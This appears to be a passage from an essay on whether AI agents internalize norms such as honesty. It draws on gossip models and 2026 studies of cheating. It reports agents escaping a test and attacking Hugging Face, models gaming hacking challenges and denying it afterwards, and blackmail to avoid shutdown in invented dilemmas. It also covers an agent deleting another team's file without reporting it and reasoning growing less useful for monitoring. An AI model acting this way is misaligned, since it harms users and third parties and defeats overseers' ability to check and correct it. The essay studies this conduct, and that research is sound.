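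Suppose that a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 3, and that donors who hear that a player refused to help will refuse to help her. If a player expects to need help once, her expected loss from refusing is 3 points times the chance that her next donor has heard, so giving is better when that chance is above one in three. If she expects to need help five times, the chance only has to be above one in 15. Gossip can therefore support cooperation between strangers even if it reaches few people, as long as players expect to need help often enough.

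The usual way of keeping score also gives players a reason to help everyone, because a player's standing rises when she gives and falls when she refuses, even if she refused to help a cheat. Once most players give to everyone, cheats can exploit them, and cooperation becomes unstable again. Human groups avoid this problem partly through norms about gossip, which can distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one.

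Vallinder and Hughes followed groups over many generations, in which successful strategies passed to new agents. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model. All three models had access to reputation information, so the study is better evidence of differences in how models use reputation than of reputation making an agent cooperate. It also cannot show whether the cooperative agents would have kept giving once nobody was tracking their behavior.

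Contact between agents can spread misconduct as well as cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored. The presence of other agents evidently did not restrain them, perhaps because so many of those agents were taking part.

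### Telling agents not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) came closer to varying a sanction. The study, done for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. In each challenge, a model had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Models could cheat by searching the internet for published solutions or by reading the answer from the software that ran the test.

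With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. All but one cheated. Kouremetis then told them to solve the challenges legitimately and not to look up the answers, and they still cheated. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating.

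An agent that valued honesty for its own sake should not need the threat of failure to keep it from cheating. If the threat caused most of the drop in cheating, much of the improvement came from models complying to avoid failing. But the strictest instructions also made clear what counted as cheating, so some models may have understood the rule better. Models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test software. They may have switched to violations they thought less likely to count, or read a rule against web searches too literally.

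Four models cheated more under the strictest instructions. This is weak evidence that threats backfire, because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions, so one more violation would raise a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points.

The threatened penalty also ended with the task. No other agents or users would remember that a model had cheated, so the study varied a sanction but not the models' lasting reputations. Reputation might have had a larger effect, or none if the models ignored anything beyond the current task.

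AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models attempted to cheat less often, at 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. An automated monitor identified the violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds.

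Some of these models knew that they were breaking a rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

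AISI cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. In one case, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code to reach internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. The model may have been more persistent than dishonest. But we would also expect an agent to break a rule to keep going if it cared about completing the task and followed rules only when they didn't get in the way.

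### Teaching reasons

Norms can also be taught without punishment or threats. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did extreme things in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The model's original training predated Anthropic's report, so it could not have learned to recognize the test from that report.

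| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

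The examples in the second row all showed an assistant refusing to do wrong, but they made little difference. Examples that also explained the refusal worked much better. In the last row's examples, the model gave advice and never had to resist a temptation itself, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The quality of the explanations also mattered a great deal. Misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

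Training on advice also carried over better to other situations than training on cases like the test. The latter lowered misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits, and the model trained on advice did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

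A person who has internalized honesty should be honest even in situations she wasn't prepared for. By that standard, the advice came closer to producing internalization than the examples of refusal did. But honesty in new situations is only part of the definition. The tests did not vary whether misconduct would be discovered or remembered, so they cannot show whether a model valued honesty or had learned a broad habit of giving principled answers.

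The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems that behave well, and in one comparison the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Gintis's model did not settle whether stories can sustain a norm without shunning. These experiments suggest that, for a language model, stories can do much to sustain a norm even without shunning.

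The model's sense of its own identity also affected its behavior. It behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated these dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems often do in science fiction. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. Social identity theory predicts something similar in people who change groups.

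The model's written reasoning changed as well. Before the advice, it might call blackmail a grey area and then argue that its goal required it. In one example after the advice, it listed blackmail among five options and rejected it as a violation of its values. A partner in the envelope game would still be wary of this agent, because it considered blackmail before rejecting it.

### Would the lesson last?

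Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement survived further training. They ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage, and the version with the best earlier training continued to improve.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically wear away norms learned from text. But the tasks targeted harmless behaviour, so the scores supported the norms. In terms of *q*, breaking a norm seldom raised the score. The harder case is training in which cheating raises the score, and the team says it does not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it. The experiment therefore does little to test Byrnes's prediction that success-based training will wear away imitated norms.

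Models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to an InternetUA report on Anthropic research from August 2026. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that an agent may generalize from small violations that happened to score well. A grader's mistakes could therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number of violations it rewarded, because each rewarded violation may also weaken norms that the task never tested.

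The prompt used in training can strongly affect what a model learns from examples of good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to be ruthless and stop at nothing to achieve its goals before examples in which the assistant behaved well, then removed the instruction after training. This reduced misconduct more than training on the same examples without the instruction. The model may have learned to behave well even under pressure to do otherwise, which is harder than behaving well without that pressure.

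Models trained on the same examples of good behaviour can also end up with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could generalize to different values if their documents had described different principles.

These successes may not be typical. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that most of their methods worked much less well than the best ones. The narrow effects suggest that a developer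 cannot assume a norm taught in one setting will hold in another.

Checking is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out its chance of being caught without writing it down, developers lose some of the advantage they had over Frank's shopkeeper. Lindsey's team is therefore trying to inspect the model's internal activity.

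### Cheating rates across models

The widest comparison of recent models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

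Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are the rates for eight of them, including the lowest and the highest:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
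| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

None of these models would normally have had a lasting reputation during training, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Something other than the lack of reputation must account for most of that difference, such as what the training rewarded, how well the graders caught violations, or what the developer taught the model about its conduct. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that cheating depends largely on training techniques and not only on ability.

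The maker's reputation does not explain the spread either, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. They differ in generation and probably in size, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it shows that conduct can vary widely among models from the same company.

Every model might still cheat less if others remembered what it had done, and the worst might improve the most. Gray Swan's test cannot measure this effect because it has no condition with lasting reputational stakes. But the low rates at the top of the table show that an agent can behave well on most tasks without such stakes, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that good conduct requires them.

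GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating could come from having learned to value honest work. It could also come from having learned that developers usually catch cheating, from training on many similar tasks, or from sometimes recognizing that it is being tested. Good conduct on a test therefore doesn't establish that an agent has internalized a norm.

Gray Swan also averages over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8 per cent could come from a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Such a model might break the rules only in a few predictable circumstances. Cheating spread thinly over all the scenarios would look more like occasional error.

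High rates are also ambiguous. The agent that deleted another team's file may not have cared about the other team, or it may not have checked whether anyone was using the file. Its failure to report the deletion could have been concealment or the same carelessness. A model that valued other people's work but often failed to notice how its actions would affect that work could score badly on such tasks.

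It is also unclear what these rates predict about more serious temptations. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is reasonable if the same disposition causes cheating in both. But people's honesty does not change with the stakes in any simple way, as the contrast between the wallet experiment and Gneezy's showed.

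The rankings may also depend on the tasks. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's cybersecurity tests and less in Gray Swan's. The two groups tested different models several months apart, so OpenAI may have improved its training in the meantime. Or a model may behave well when tidying shared storage but worse when its task is to break into a computer.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (2022) treats motivation as a matter of degree, from purely instrumental to purely intrinsic, and suggests estimating it by how much compliance changes when outside rewards change. An agent that cheats in 1 per cent of runs under threat and 30 per cent without one would count as mostly instrumental, while one that cheats in 5 per cent either way would count as more intrinsically motivated, even though it cheats more often under threat. Gray Swan's figures give each model's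 rate under only one set of conditions, which isn't enough to tell which kind of agent it is.
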